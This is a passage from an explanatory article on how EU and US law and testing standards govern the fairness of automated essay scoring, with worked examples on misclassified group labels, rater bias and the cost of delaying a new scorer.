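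These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). EU data protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

### Federal review of American state tests

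The United States has no comparable law for automated scoring, but the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 regulates the tests that states must give in reading, mathematics and science. These tests must be valid and reliable for their purposes and consistent with "nationally recognized professional and technical testing standards". This requirement gives the 2014 *Standards* some legal force for state tests.

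States submit evidence about their tests to the federal education department, and outside experts review it. The department's 2018 peer review guide requires documented, standardised scoring procedures that produce reliable and meaningful results. It also requires tests to be fair across groups of pupils, including English learners and pupils with disabilities. For machine scoring, the guide's examples of evidence include how the state validated and monitored the algorithm, and human–machine agreement by gender, ethnicity and type of disability.

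If the evidence falls short, the department can attach conditions to a state's federal funding. But the reviewers only read what the state submits and do not rescore essays themselves. They usually see the evidence after pupils have first taken the test. The examples of evidence are suggestions, so a state can document its scoring in other ways. Texas, for instance, published agreement figures for seven groups but not for pupils with disabilities.

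This review does not cover the GRE, the TOEFL or a teacher's chatbot, though other laws cover some of the gap. Rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act require exams for admission to higher education to reflect a person's aptitude or achievement rather than an impairment, unless the exam is meant to measure the impaired skill. These rules come close to banning one kind of construct-irrelevant variance.

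Race and national origin have weaker protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can sue under it only over intentional discrimination. A family that proved an engine scored a group 0.2 standard deviations too low would still have to show that the discrimination was intentional.

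### When group data are missing

Testing bodies object that they cannot check whether scoring is fair to groups they cannot identify. Some never ask about ethnicity or first language, and EU law treats data on ethnic origin and health as especially sensitive. The objection is weak for American state tests, because states must already report results by race, disability, income and English-learner status. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

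A programme can also ask a sample of volunteers and keep their answers apart from the scoring. Where even this is impossible, it may have to infer groups from names or neighbourhoods. Such guesses make a gap look smaller than it is. If a share a of the people labelled as group A belong to group B, a share b of those labelled B belong to A, and the wrong labels are unrelated to the scoring error, then

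observed gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

If one in five inferred group labels is wrong in each group, a true gap of 0.15 standard deviations appears as 0.09, which is below a limit of 0.10. Inferred labels can therefore reveal a problem but are a poor basis for ruling one out. Experiments that rewrite the same answer in another dialect need no personal data, but they test only the features the researchers thought to change.

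### One standard for people and machines

Defenders of automated scoring complain that human raters seldom face the same group-by-group checks. The wording of the *Standards* partly supports them. Standard 3.8 covers both kinds of scoring, but its comment calls for the precision of human scores in each group only "where sample sizes permit" and sets no such condition for automated scoring. In 2013, state school officials and test publishers issued guidelines that hold AI scoring to "the same standards for accuracy and reliability" as human scoring.

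Human scoring can be unfair. *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper by the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, criticises having a second person read only some of the answers. If each rater wrongly gives a zero to one in five answers that deserve a point, a pupil with one reader has a 20 per cent chance of losing the point. Having two independent readers and a supervisor who settles disagreements correctly reduces that chance to 4 per cent. Machines have routinely matched or exceeded the quality of human scores on grammar, mechanics and usage, according to the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*.

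There is still good reason to demand more evidence before a machine replaces human raters. Suppose individual raters' biases for or against a group's essays average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If 100 raters split the group's essays equally, their biases nearly cancel, and the standard deviation of their average bias is 0.02 points. A single machine with a bias of the same typical size as one rater's applies it to every essay. Human scoring would be affected as much only by a bias that all raters share.

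The best reply to the complaint that machines are checked more strictly than people is to check people more. Nesbitt and Quesen call for bias training, first for the people who write the rubrics and then for raters. A fair score should be defined the same way whether a person or a machine assigns it. Meeting that definition may even be easier for a machine, which can rescore 10,000 altered essays overnight without being influenced by having scored the originals.

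### The cost of waiting

Strict rules can also delay the use of a better scorer, which harms pupils. But the scorer may be better only on average. In a hypothetical case, human scoring puts 10 per cent of 100,000 pupils a year in the wrong performance level, while a new machine does so for 7 per cent of 90,000 pupils and 25 per cent of the remaining 10,000. Switching to the machine would cut total errors from 10,000 to 8,800 but raise those in the small group from 1,000 to 2,500. Waiting a year to check results by group would therefore mean 1,200 more errors overall, but using the machine unchecked for that year would mean 1,500 more in the small group.

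A programme can shorten the delay by running the machine alongside human scorers for a season without counting its scores, and it can also start with low-stakes uses. Wood and colleagues consider a machine acceptable as the only scorer for low-stakes tests and feedback, but suggest combining it with human scoring when the stakes are high.

The objection is stronger against one provision of the AI Act. Systems already on the market when the duties for high-risk systems begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private testing company therefore has a reason to keep the design of an old scoring engine, even if a new design would treat test takers more fairly.
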